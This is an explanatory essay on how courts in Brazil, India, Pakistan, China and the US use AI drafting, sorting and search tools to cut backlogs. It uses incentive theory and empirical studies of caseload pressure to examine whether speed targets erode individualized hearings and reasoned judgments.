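# Artificial intelligence for clearing court backlogs and its effect on the right to be heard and on reasoned judgments

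## Why are courts turning to AI, and what must a court still provide?

Courts in a growing number of countries use artificial intelligence (AI) in the work that leads to a judgment. Software sets hearing dates, transcribes testimony, groups similar cases, finds precedents and, increasingly, drafts decisions for judges to sign. Administrators in Brazil, India and Pakistan say they are adopting it to reduce the backlog, the stock of cases filed but not yet decided or closed. A tool adopted for that reason is considered successful if it raises throughput, the number of cases a judge or court closes in a given time. Courts also have two duties to the parties that throughput doesn't measure. They should consider each party's own facts and arguments, and they should give written reasons that let the parties see why the case was decided as it was. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether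 courts still meet these duties when they use tools chosen for speed.

### How large the backlogs are

Brazil's courts began 2026 with 75,011,830 pending cases, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). The count comes from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which administers the country's courts. Edson Fachin, who presides over both the CNJ and the Supreme Federal Court, cited the caseload in June 2026 while launching an AI platform for identifying abusive and mass-produced lawsuits. He said it reflected a state response that is still inefficient. The number of pending cases has fallen from 84.4 million in 2023 and 79.1 million in 2024, even though people file more cases every year.

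The number of judges has not kept up with those filings. Campos (2026), in *Data Venia*, a column in the newspaper Correio Braziliense, reports that new cases rose 61%, from about 25.3 million in 2009 to 40.7 million in 2025, while the number of judges grew 18%, from 13,683 to 16,108. That is roughly 1,850 new cases per judge in 2009 and 2,530 in 2025. Vanessa Ribeiro Mateus, who heads the national judges' association, accepts in the same column that the public may fairly demand faster justice, but adds that efficiency also depends on staff, investment and a career that keeps good people. The state is one of the main litigants, chiefly in tax collection and social security, so part of the caseload comes from choices that government agencies could make differently, with or without AI.

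The average Brazilian judge closed 2,389 cases in 2024 and had 4,300 still pending, according to the CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025). The European averages in the same table are 252 and 145. The often-quoted rate of 8.6 cases per judge per working day is for 2023 and comes from the CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2024* (2024). *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of court AI in Brazil, China and the United States, describes these as final rulings and notes that judges must also decide procedural motions and requests about evidence. The CNJ's own term is "cases resolved", which is broader because it can include settlements. At 8.6 cases in an eight-hour day, a judge has about 56 minutes for each, with no time set aside for hearings. Judges manage this because they have staff, about fifteen per judge (278,826 for 18,748 judges), and clerks were drafting decisions for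 judges to sign long before language models existed.

The 33 judges of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the country's highest court for non-constitutional matters, received almost 500,000 cases in 2025, about 15,000 each. The STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2025) compares this with France's Court of Cassation and Council of State, which have around 200 judges each and decide 10,000 to 20,000 cases a year on average.

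Pakistan has far fewer cases, but also far fewer judges. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), a field experiment that gave trial judges an AI assistant, puts the backlog at 2.26 million cases in 2024, about 82% of them in the trial courts. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 8 in Brazil, 22 in the European Union and 30 in England and Wales. The judges in the experiment decided an average of 115 cases a month and reported spending 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, which works out to about 37 minutes per case.

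India had 56.4 million pending cases in July 2026, according to a law minister's reply to parliament reported in Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026) (a crore is ten million). District and subordinate courts held 49.8 million of these. Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* (2026) reports that 81,275 of the district cases were more than thirty years old. Data For India (2026) found that five states account for 96% of the cases older than twenty years, so a national average is a poor guide to how long a given litigant will wait.

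Delay itself harms people waiting for a decision, such as a dismissed worker or a prisoner awaiting trial. The harm continues every month that the case is undecided, and meanwhile witnesses forget or die. In Brazil, the average pending case was four years old at the end of 2024. The average was five years and three months for cases at the enforcement stage, where a creditor or a winning party tries to collect.

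### What the tools do

Brazil has the longest list of court software in use. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Brazil* (2026), an Oxford survey of AI in the country's justice system, cites 178 AI projects in the courts. It also reports that nearly half of Brazilian courts used generative AI, the kind that writes text, in 2024. Some of these tools are much more closely involved in the court's decision than others.

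Scheduling and record-keeping tools are the furthest removed from deciding cases. MANADUS, in the Brazilian state of Roraima, uses fixed rules, not machine learning, to assign warrants to bailiffs by zone and location. According to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm*, the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, ordered all subordinate courts to record witness depositions with the transcription software Adalat.AI from November 2025.

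A sorting tool classifies, ranks or groups cases or documents before a person acts on them. It typically converts each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and then measures the distance between the lists. The STJ's ATHOS system groups appeals by similarity of meaning so that the court can pick out those that raise the same legal question.

Search and summary tools rank stored documents by relevance to a query and condense what they find. India's SUPACE extracts facts from the parties' papers and suggests precedents, though the legal publisher SCC Online notes that its use remains limited to criminal matters before two high courts. Drafting tools play a more direct part in judging, using a language model to write summaries, reports, reasons or whole judgments for a judge to revise. ASSIS, at the state court of Rio de Janeiro, draws on a judge's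 earlier decisions to draft new ones in that judge's style.

A risk score bears directly on the outcome of a case. It gives the judge a statistical estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss court or reoffend. Software calculates the score by comparing the defendant's recorded characteristics with those of past defendants whose later conduct is known. The best-known example is COMPAS, which courts in parts of the United States consult at sentencing.

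In the most automated systems, a decision takes effect without a judge's involvement. Ferrari and colleagues mention local "robojudges" in China. Brazilian courts have explored models that would propose sentences based on historical data, but the Blavatnik School of Government reports that none is in use. Some routine work still comes close to full automation. In the federal courts of Rio Grande do Norte, a system called SAAJUS reads a tax-enforcement petition, prepares the first order in the case and forwards it for signature.

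How far a tool is from the final decision is only a rough guide to how much it influences that decision. Ferrari and colleagues grade predictive tools by risk, with software that flags time-barred claims at the low end and software that classifies lawsuits in the middle. They give a high-risk rating to a tool that finds similar cases so that a judge can use the earlier rulings as models, although it appears to be only a kind of search. This grading seems right, because a judge who starts from someone else's ruling has already taken a view of what kind of case this is.

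### How a language model linked to a legal database writes a draft

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly choosing among likely continuations, so the same request can produce different drafts. It can also produce a citation to a case that never existed, which can look just as plausible as a real one. Developers reduce this problem by linking the model to a collection of real documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

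JudgeGPT, the assistant that Mehmood and colleagues built for Pakistan's trial judges, is a well-documented example. (The article by Ferrari and colleagues has the same name.) The builders split 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes into passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each passage overlaps its neighbour by 128 tokens, so that a sentence near the edge keeps its context. When a judge types a question, a standard keyword search called BM25 scores the passages by the words they share with it, giving rarer words more weight. The system adds the ten best passages to the question, along with standing instructions that the judge does not see, including one to cite only the cases supplied. The model, from OpenAI's older GPT-4 family, then writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to check the source.

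A keyword search can still miss a relevant precedent that uses different words. The model also draws on its general training, so it can still invent material, though retrieval makes this less likely. The database holds the law of Pakistan but not the case papers, so the model receives the facts and the parties' arguments only if the judge types or pastes them in. ASSIS instead reads the electronic case file directly. With either design, the draft can respond to a party's argument only if the text given to the model includes that argument.

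### What a court owes the parties

The best-known statement of these duties is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. It entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, whenever the tribunal decides a criminal charge or a dispute over civil rights and obligations. Brazil's constitution guarantees the right to answer the other side and mount a full defence, and Pakistan's has expressly guaranteed the right to a fair trial since 2010.

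From here on, an "individualized hearing" means that someone with the power to decide on a party's own facts and arguments considers them. It need not be oral, and many courts decide on paper. But a clerk who reads the whole file without having the power to decide does not provide such a hearing, and neither does a judge who signs the decision without reading the file.

Article 6 does not mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the Convention, derived the duty to give them from the idea of a fair hearing. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant facing eviction had argued that the landlord's claim came too late. The Spanish appeal court ruled for the landlord without addressing this argument. The European Court found a violation because nobody could tell from the judgment whether the appeal court had rejected the argument or overlooked it. The European Court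 also held, in *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), that judges need not give a detailed answer to every argument. Reasoned justification is therefore the duty to state reasons that answer the parties' main arguments and explain the outcome, and a short judgment can satisfy it.

Brazilian law puts the duty in writing, and in more detail. Article 93, item IX, of the Constitution requires courts to give reasons for all their decisions and makes a decision without them void. Article 489 of the Civil Procedure Code of 2015 then lists what does not count as reasoning. A judge fails the test by:

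- quoting or paraphrasing a statute without explaining its connection to the case;
- using vague legal concepts without saying why they apply;
- giving reasons that would justify any other decision equally well;
- leaving unanswered an argument that could, in theory, overturn the conclusion;
- citing a precedent without identifying its grounds and showing that the case fits them;
- departing from a precedent that a party relied on without showing that the case differs or that the precedent no longer holds.

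The legislature wrote this list well before courts had language models, but it could also describe how a careless machine-written judgment would fail. In practice the standard is less strict than the list suggests. The Supreme Federal Court held in 2010 that brief reasons satisfy the constitutional rule and that a court need not examine each allegation in detail. Indian lawyers describe the duty in similar terms. SCC Online calls reasons the heart and soul of a judicial order, and an order without them arbitrary.

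The right to a trial within a reasonable time ranks equally with these rights. Article 6 guarantees it in the same sentence as a fair hearing, Brazil added it to its constitution in 2004, and the Supreme Court of India has held since 1979 that the guarantee of personal liberty includes a right to a speedy trial. The Strasbourg court judges delay by the complexity of the case, the conduct of the parties and the authorities, and what the applicant stands to lose. A temporary backlog may excuse a state that acts promptly to clear it, but a chronic one does not. An administrator who buys software to shorten the queue is therefore serving a legal right, and anyone who wants judges to write every word themselves has to consider the litigants who would wait longer.

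### What would count as value drift

The worry about speed is usually value drift, rather than a court openly giving up hearing people. Value drift means that a court's work gradually comes to serve something other than the legal values the court professes, without anyone having decided on the change. A parliament that introduces one-page judgments for small claims is not an example, because it has made a choice that voters can see and a later parliament can reverse. Drift happens while the rules on hearings and reasons stay the same.

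One likely cause is throughput pressure, which means targets, rankings, promotion rules or sheer caseload that reward closing cases faster. The first national target that Brazil's CNJ (2025) adopted for 2026 is an explicit example, since it calls for courts to decide more cases than litigants file. Another likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other available information. Global Voices reports scholars' concern that a judge under a heavy workload may give way to a suggested precedent or priority without noticing. SCC Online argues that judges who used to construct reasons now audit reasons supplied by a system, and that the audit gets lighter as the practice becomes routine. This is an argument about what is likely, and SCC Online offers no measurements to support it. The argument also tends to assume that judges used to write their reasons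 alone, which was never quite true in a Brazilian court with fifteen staff to each judge. A fair test has to compare courts that use AI with how the same courts actually worked before.

The most direct evidence would be judgments that leave the parties' arguments unanswered. A researcher can list the main points in the parties' submissions and check which ones the judgment addresses, comparing cases from before and after a court adopts an AI tool. The earlier cases are needed for comparison because overworked judges already skipped arguments before courts used these tools.

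Missed exceptions are harder to find than reasons that would fit any case. Suppose a court groups a thousand claims against a bank over an interest rate, and one borrower says someone forged the signature. If that borrower receives the standard ruling, the error won't show in statistics on closed cases, and someone has to read the file to find it. Reasons that would fit any case are already a defect under the Brazilian code, but repeated wording alone proves little, since similar cases should get similar reasons. The test is whether the ruling connects the rule to anything particular in the file.

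A last sign would be judges overriding the tool's recommendations less often. The tool may have improved, or the judges may have stopped checking it. To tell which, a researcher needs cases in which the tool is known to be wrong. If judges catch a smaller share of those errors after a year of use than in the first month, the decline in overrides reflects weaker checking rather than a better tool.

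## How could a target for speed change the way cases are decided?

A court's records show how many cases each judge closed last month. Checking how carefully the judge considered them means comparing the judgments with the case files, and courts rarely pay anyone to do that. This difference alone can cause a court's values to drift toward speed, even when judges are diligent and administrators mean well.

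### Why effort follows the count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard economic model of the problem. In earlier models, a worker had one task, so a larger bonus led to more effort. In their model, several tasks compete for the worker's attention, so the bonus also affects how the worker divides it. If a factory pays by the piece and can count pieces more easily than judge their quality, its workers may make more pieces of lower quality. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, one teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

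The same reasoning applies to a judge who divides the day between closing cases and hearing the parties carefully. Suppose a minute of either is equally tiring. Let *a* be the reward for a minute of closing cases and *b* the reward for a minute of care. If *a* is larger than *b*, the judge gains from every minute moved from care to closing cases, and so has reason to move them all. The court could prevent this by raising *b* to the level of *a*, but only if it could measure care well. With a poor measure, such as the share of a judge's rulings that a higher court overturns, the reward would depend a good deal on luck, and workers in the model want extra pay for bearing that risk. So *b* has to stay small, and the court can protect careful hearing only by keeping *a* small too. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result is that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should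 be for any other task that competes with it. Under some conditions, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

Most judges already earn a fixed salary, which is roughly the best arrangement under the model. Pressure to decide cases faster acts like a bonus, because it ties promotion, rankings and reputation to speed. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) describes meetings of US federal appeals judges at which each judge has to explain the status of every assigned opinion that has not come out within a set period, such as ninety days. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who generally favoured measurement, warned that judges who think they are judged only on speed will work faster, and that their decisions may get considerably worse. Huang points out that this is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

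The model leaves out professional conscience, and many judges care more about deciding correctly than about their place in a ranking. But even a conscientious judge has limited time, and a high enough target will leave too little of it to consider each case carefully.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy that doesn't involve rewards, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A court could give uncontested debt claims to registrars and count how many they process, while judges hear contested cases with no target. A drafting tool doesn't separate the work this way if the same judge edits the draft and decides the case.

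### A judge's day in minutes

An invented example shows how much the target matters. A judge works 480 minutes a day and decides 8 cases, spending 60 minutes on each: 20 reading the file, 10 deciding and 30 writing. The court then buys a drafting tool. Instead of writing for 30 minutes, the judge now spends 5 minutes editing the draft and 10 checking it against the file, which cuts the time per case to 45 minutes.

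| Minutes | No tool, 8 cases | Tool, 8 cases | Tool, 10 cases | Tool, 12 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Deciding | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing or editing | 30 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Checking the draft | none | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Needed per case | 60 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Needed per day | 480 | 360 | 450 | 540 |
| Left over from 480 | 0 | 120 | 30 | 60 short |

If the target stays at 8 cases a day, the tool frees 120 minutes. The judge can spend 15 more minutes on every case, or keep seven cases at 45 minutes and give a hard eighth case almost three hours. If the target rises to 10, the judge can decide two more cases each day with no loss to the parties, because there is still time to read, decide and check each case as before, with half an hour left over.

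A target of 12 cases a day leaves 40 minutes per case, 5 fewer than each case needs. Editing already takes only 5 minutes, so the missing time has to come from reading, deciding or checking. Taking it from reading cuts the judge's time with the file by a quarter, and taking it from deciding or checking cuts that step by half. Whichever step the judge shortens, the court's statistics show 12 closures a day, up from 8.

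Checking is probably the easiest step to shorten, because the draft looks finished, most drafts will be acceptable, and a judge loses nothing by skipping the check on a good one. A judge who stopped checking would need only 35 minutes per case and could close 13 a day. If administrators then came to expect 13, a judge who still checked would appear slow.

Supporters of the tools can fairly answer part of this concern by pointing out that clerks and templates already did much of the drafting. Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom is a Brazilian federal judge, describe judges who spend hours reading long electronic files that differ in only a few features, then write nearly identical judgments. In the example, when a clerk drafts and the judge reviews, the judge already spends about 45 minutes per case, and the tool saves the clerk's 30 minutes without reducing what the judge does for the parties.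 But because drafts can reach the judge faster, the judge's own reading and checking become the step that holds up the court, and administrators will want to shorten that step next.

Ferrari and colleagues also report the claims that judges relieved of repetitive work concentrate on complex issues and that some systems have cut processing time by more than half. Their source for both is IBM, which sells such systems. The example shows that the first claim can be true, but that depends on who gets the 120 minutes. A court that bought the tool to clear its backlog has already committed that time to people whose cases are waiting.

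### What the people in the queue lose

An administrator who chooses a target of 12 decisions a day may have a good reason. Suppose litigants file 10 cases a day with this judge, who decides 8. Over a year of 220 working days, the backlog grows by 440 cases. After four years it stands at 1,760, and a person who files a new case waits a year before the judge opens the file. If the judge then decides 10 cases a day, the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink. At 12 a day, the judge clears it in four years.

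A judge working carefully on one case doesn't see the people still waiting for a hearing. A creditor who needs the money now may settle for much less than the claim is worth, and a debtor who knows this has a strong reason to delay. The outcome then depends on the delay, and no judge has considered either side's arguments. A litigant who gives up after three years has had no individualized hearing, so spending less time on each case doesn't always make the process less fair. After an hour on a routine claim, another minute may add little, while spending that minute on the next case in the queue may bring that litigant's hearing forward.

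Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, treats court delay as a crisis of judicial power in its own right, alongside political attacks on judges in several countries. Litigants who can't get a decision turn to private mediation or arbitration, and the courts lose part of their role. Gentile doubts that AI can fully solve this, because people also expect to take part in the process and be able to contest the result.

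The court also has options other than 8 cases or 12. In the example, a second judge with the same tool, working at 45 minutes per case, could clear the backlog of 1,760 in 176 working days, or a little under ten months, provided the first judge kept up with new filings. The court would not have to take 5 minutes from any case. It would have to pay for the second judge, though, while raising the target would require no extra spending.

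### What happened when an appeals board doubled its output

Researchers have studied several courts and tribunals that came under pressure to work faster without AI. The starkest case is the US Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions on asylum and deportation and belongs to the Department of Justice, not the judiciary. In February 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear the Board's backlog of about 56,000 cases quickly. The next month its acting chair extended a "streamlined" procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals, which made up most of the Board's work. Under this procedure, one member normally decided an appeal instead of the usual three, and could affirm the immigration judge's decision without writing an opinion.

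The Board doubled its output almost immediately, according to the federal judiciary's newsletter, which Huang quotes. *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, confirms that the backlog shrank. Decisions favouring asylum seekers fell by more than half from the four years before the change to the four years after it. The Board affirmed without opinion in 44% of its asylum decisions.

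The fall in favourable decisions doesn't prove that the Board got more cases wrong. Some appeals from the backlog may have been weak and deserved a quick answer. Ashcroft also cut the Board from 23 members to 11 in 2003, so the people deciding changed along with the procedure. The loss of reasons is easier to establish. An affirmance without opinion approved the result of the earlier decision but not necessarily its reasoning, so the applicant couldn't tell what the Board thought of the arguments on appeal.

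Many applicants then went to the federal courts. The rate of appeal rose sharply, partly because more decisions upheld deportation and partly, it seems, because so many came without an explanation. An appeal can also postpone removal, which gives people a reason to file one even when the decision is good. In the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, appeals from federal agencies rose by about 2,400 a year between 2001 and 2005, which was nearly half of the court's total previous caseload. In October 2005 the court gave up its tradition of offering oral argument in almost every case and began to decide most asylum and deportation appeals on paper. Nobody at the immigration agency seems to have foreseen this. The Board's figures had improved, but much of the work had moved to judges who had no say in the change.

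A similar dispute broke out in 2026 over a Justice Department rule, issued in February, that allowed the Board to choose which appeals to review. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reports that new appeals to the Board doubled in the year to September 2025, while the number of cases the Board completed fell by more than 20%. Jacobs (2026), writing for a group that favours lower immigration, supported the rule in *CIS Comments on the Immigration Courts' Appellate Efficiency Rule* as a way to reduce the backlog. Former members of the Board opposed it in the *Comment from Former Appellate Immigration Judges* (2026), arguing from their own experience that due process requires a meaningful appeal within the agency. A federal court set aside key parts of the rule in March.

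Officials announced both the 2002 procedure and the 2026 rule, and opponents could fight them in public, so neither is an example of value drift. The federal courts' response to the sharp rise in appeals after 2002 is much closer to one.

### Fewer reversals in unrelated cases

Judges had long suspected that a heavy caseload makes appeals courts more willing to uphold lower-court rulings. Reversal rates had fallen over the decades as caseloads grew, but this was weak evidence because the mix of cases had also changed. If more prisoners file weak appeals, for instance, the caseload rises and the share of successful appeals falls, even if judges review rulings as strictly as before.

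Huang got around this by using the immigration surge. Caseloads rose by more than 40% in the Second Circuit and in the Ninth, which covers California and other western states, but changed little in the other regional appeals courts. Huang looked only at civil appeals from the ordinary trial courts, on subjects such as contracts, copyright and civil rights. Immigration cases go straight from the Board to the appeals courts, so they couldn't have affected these civil cases at the trial stage. If civil outcomes changed in the two courts with the surge and nowhere else, the likely reason was that judges and staff had less time.

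Huang found that from 1999 to 2001 the Second Circuit overturned at least part of the lower court's ruling in about 10% of civil appeals, and the Ninth Circuit in about 13%. Three years into the surge, both rates had fallen by about 4 percentage points, while the rates in the other courts stayed roughly level. The result held when Huang removed cases in which a party had no lawyer, and again when he removed those involving the federal government, whose lawyers the surge had also made busier.

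An earlier episode in the Second Circuit supports the same explanation. By the spring of 1998, five of its thirteen seats were vacant because the Senate was not confirming nominees. Reversals dropped during the shortage and rebounded once new judges filled four of the seats. Politics can't easily explain both the drop and the rebound, because the departures and the new appointments each increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents. A change in legal doctrine is just as unlikely an explanation, since doctrine would have had to shift one way and back within about two years.

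A litigant reading the court's opinions would still have found the familiar standards for reviewing a trial judge's ruling, but the effect of those standards had changed without anyone deciding that it should. Huang warns that courts in different regions could come to apply the same standard with different strictness in this way. The Supreme Court would have trouble noticing, because it looks for differences in what lower courts write.

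Huang's data don't identify individual judges, so they can't show whether the change came from judges, clerks, shorter arguments or something else. More deference may also have been sensible. An appeals court's main advantage over a trial judge is time to reflect, and a court that has lost this advantage might introduce errors by intervening as often as before. Posner wrote in 2006 that the federal appeals courts had absorbed their growing caseloads relatively painlessly, and that he had no impression that quality had fallen. But greater deference put people who appealed at a disadvantage, and their chance of winning came to depend on how many immigration cases were before the same court.

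### What Israeli judges did with fewer cases

If pressure makes judges less thorough, a lighter caseload should make them more thorough. Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, tested this using a 2012 reform in Israel. To try evening court sessions, the government appointed six senior registrars, who have the full powers of a judge in small civil cases, to two of the country's six magistrates' court districts. It chose these districts because their main courthouses were in convenient city centres and already had security guards in the evening, not because of the districts' performance. The appointments cut each judge's civil caseload there by about 14%, while caseloads elsewhere hardly changed. The judges had no reason to think that anyone was studying their work, since the official experiment was about opening hours.

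Law students supervised by the researchers read and coded the files of 2,085 small claims, drawn at random from those that all six districts resolved in 2011 and 2014. The claims were for up to 33,500 shekels, and the parties normally had no lawyers. Engel and Weinshall left out cases decided by the new registrars, so the comparison covers only how the existing judges behaved once they had more time.

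| | Relieved districts, 2011 | Relieved districts, 2014 | Other districts, 2011 | Other districts, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on the merits | 20% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| Judge wrote a ruling in chambers | 46% | 66% | 52% | 54% |
| Average length of ruling, in pages | 1.42 | 2.48 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
| Plaintiff won in full | 9% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| Share of the claim recovered | 32% | 47% | 34% | 36% |

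Judges with fewer cases more often decided who was right, instead of settling the case or disposing of it summarily. They also gave longer reasons, but did not finish cases significantly sooner. An administrator who looked only at time to judgment would have seen almost no benefit from the six appointments, although plaintiffs were almost three times as likely to win in full.

The change is surprisingly large for a 14% cut in caseload, which is a reason for some caution. Only two districts were relieved, and something else may have happened in them between 2011 and 2014. The findings on settlements and on who pays the legal costs weaken under stricter statistical tests, and an apparent rise in the hearing of witnesses disappears once the researchers allow for differences between cases. Nobody knows which outcomes were correct, so the longer rulings and additional wins for plaintiffs could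 in principle be mistakes. Litigants appealed only two cases in the whole sample, so in small claims the appeal and reversal rates would be almost no help in judging whether judges had become more careless or more careful.

Engel and Weinshall suggest several reasons why plaintiffs gained. A plaintiff has to prove the claim, and a judge needs time to work through the proof. Dismissing a claim leaves things as they are, which may feel safer to a tired judge. Overworked judges may also prefer to give each side something, hoping that neither will appeal. *Judging Fast or Slow*, a later analysis of the same reform, reports that the lighter caseload particularly helped female and Arab plaintiffs. One mechanism it considers is that hurried judges rely more on implicit bias.

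Older research suggested that appointing more judges was a waste of money. *The productivity of judges in the courts of Israel* reports that the country's courts completed the same number of cases however many judges they had, because existing judges slowed down enough to offset each appointment. Engel and Weinshall note similar findings from Slovenia and Spain, and conflicting ones from Brazil, where one study found no benefit from more staff and a later one found that courts performed better. The Israeli judges may have taken the extra time as leisure. The small-claims study supports the more charitable explanation that judges closed fewer cases because they spent longer on each. Researchers who counted only closures could not see what that extra time achieved.

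The Israeli finding is the best evidence for the hopeful view of drafting tools, because judges who gained time appear to have spent it on the parties without anyone telling them to. However, they gained that time because new colleagues joined them, and they were given no new target. Mehmood and colleagues' trial in Pakistan is a closer test because its judges received software rather than new colleagues.

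### Which decision takes the fewest minutes

Time pressure affects the two sides of a case unequally, because some decisions take longer to reach and justify. Ruggero Aldisert, a federal appeals judge whom Huang cites, warned that overloaded courts may affirm some rulings because a reversal needs a researched opinion. In the Israeli small claims, settlement and summary judgment were the quicker outcomes, and plaintiffs won less when judges used them more.

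Criminal sentencing shows the same pattern. US federal guidelines recommend a range of sentences for each offence, and a judge who departs from the range has to explain why. Best and Tiede found, according to Engel and Weinshall's review of earlier research, that judges with heavy caseloads were less likely to go below the range in cases that might have deserved it, so some defendants served longer terms. A study of Pennsylvania, however, found no significant link between caseload and sentences. Still, the guidelines resemble an AI recommendation in that overriding them takes more work than agreeing.

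A drafting tool might reduce this bias toward affirming. If judges affirm too often because reversals take longer to write, software that drafts either opinion in a minute removes that reason. But reversing would still require more careful reading, because the judge has to find the error in the record, and a judge who reads too quickly to find it will affirm.

### Targets for judges and for whole courts

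The pressure in these examples came mostly from caseload, but formal quotas also give judges a personal stake. In March 2018 James McHenry, who ran the US immigration courts, announced that from October a judge would need to complete 700 cases a year, or 2.8 a day over 250 working days, for a satisfactory rating. The Justice Department put the existing average at 678, so a typical judge would have to do only slightly more, but the quota would be much harder to meet for a judge whose court had an unusual share of long asylum cases. Another benchmark called for judges to finish 95% of full hearings on the first date set for them, which counts against a judge who adjourns so that an applicant can obtain a document from abroad. The judges' union objected that the quotas gave judges a personal interest in how quickly a hearing ended. The government suspended the quotas in October 2021.

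The quotas included a check on quality, since a judge's rating also required that higher bodies send back fewer than 15% of the judge's decisions. Under the several-tasks model, a second measure of this kind is needed, but this one was weak because it covered only appealed cases and depended on how closely the Board of Immigration Appeals read them. If the Board is also hurrying, it will send fewer cases back, and the immigration judges' scores will improve. Huang adds that reversal rates are not very informative without detailed knowledge of the cases behind them, and that judges may start to target those rates too. The quotas' effect on outcomes is hard to establish because they applied to immigration judges across the country at once, leaving no comparison group.

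Brazil's targets apply first to courts rather than to individual judges. The CNJ and the heads of the courts have agreed on national targets every year since 2009. One of the first was to decide every case filed before 2006. A judge who needs more closures will naturally pick the short, recent files and leave the old, thick ones, so targets for old cases protect litigants whom a simple count of closures would harm. The target of deciding more cases than litigants file has the weakness that it rises with filings, which judges don't control. A court can meet either target without anyone checking how well it heard the parties.

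The targets affect individual judges through promotion. Under Brazil's constitution, productivity and promptness are criteria for promotion on merit, and a judge who holds files past the legal deadline without justification cannot be promoted. The CNJ's Resolution 106 of 2010 assigned points to these criteria. In its original version, a judge could earn up to 30 points for productivity and 25 for promptness, compared with 20 for the quality of decisions, 15 for conduct and 10 for training. This is a much milder incentive than a quota, and the court members who vote on promotions must assess quality. But that requires reading judgments, which is harder than counting them, and the two criteria that reward speed carry more than half of the points.

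The resolution also measures productivity against the average of judges in similar courts, so judges can face pressure to work faster even if no administrator sets a target of 12. If most judges in the invented example use the drafting tool to close 10 cases a day, the average rises to nearly 10. A colleague who uses the tool to spend a full hour on each case still closes 8, the norm a year earlier, but now scores below average.

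## Do courts that use AI close more cases, and do their backlogs shrink?

Courts in Shenzhen and Brazil report closing far more cases than before they adopted AI, and Brazil's national backlog is falling. Both results come mostly from comparing one year with another, and much else changed in those years. The few studies with a comparison group find that particular tools save time, but these studies cover clerical work and transcription rather than deciding cases.

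### Shenzhen's 744 cases per judge

Courts in Shenzhen, a city of about 17 million people in southern China, use an AI assistant that works on cases from filing to the draft judgment, which a judge reviews and edits. The city's Intermediate People's Court says each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average for Guangdong province (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). The article's headline is imprecise because the court counted cases per judge, not the time each case took. Courts in dozens more cities will now get the system.

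The court's numbers work out to 495 cases per judge in 2024, but other official accounts from about the same time give a higher figure. *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried by Newsgd, and China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) both report that Shenzhen's 1,173 judges handle over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each. According to both, the city's courts concluded 87,000 civil and commercial cases from July to September 2024, just after the system's launch in June, which was 31% more than a year earlier. They also report that monthly closures per civil and commercial judge rose from 33 to 49.

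| Cases per judge | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and commercial judges, July to September 2023 | 33 | 396 at that rate |
| Civil and commercial judges, July to September 2024 | 49 | 588 at that rate |
| All judges, 2024, implied by the court's 2025 figures | 41 | 495 |
| All judges, 700,000 cases divided by 1,173 judges | 50 | 597 |
| All judges, 2025 | 62 | 744 |

The figures of 495 and 597 most likely differ because they measure different things. Chinese courts publish separate totals for cases taken on and cases finished. The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), its annual report to the national legislature, gives nationwide totals of 37.49 million cases taken on and 36.20 million finished in 2025. If Shenzhen's 700,000 refers to cases taken on and its average of 495 covers cases finished, both can be right. The averages might also cover different groups of judges,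 since 700,000 cases at 495 each would need about 1,414 judges. The choice of base matters because 744 is 50% more than 495 but only 25% more than 597.

The year 2024 is a poor baseline because judges had the system for only about half of it. A judge who closed 33 cases a month for six months and 49 a month for the next six would have closed 492 that year, close to the 2024 figure of 495. The match may be a coincidence, since the monthly figures leave out criminal and other judges. If it isn't, output per judge rose by another quarter after the first months with the tool. Better software or more practice could explain that rise, but so could longer hours or more filings.

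In the early results, total closures rose 31% while closures per judge rose 48.5%, so the per-judge figure must be based on about 12% fewer judges than the year before. Some judges may have moved to other work, or the court may have changed whom it counts. Either way, the 31% is the better guide to how many more litigants got a decision.

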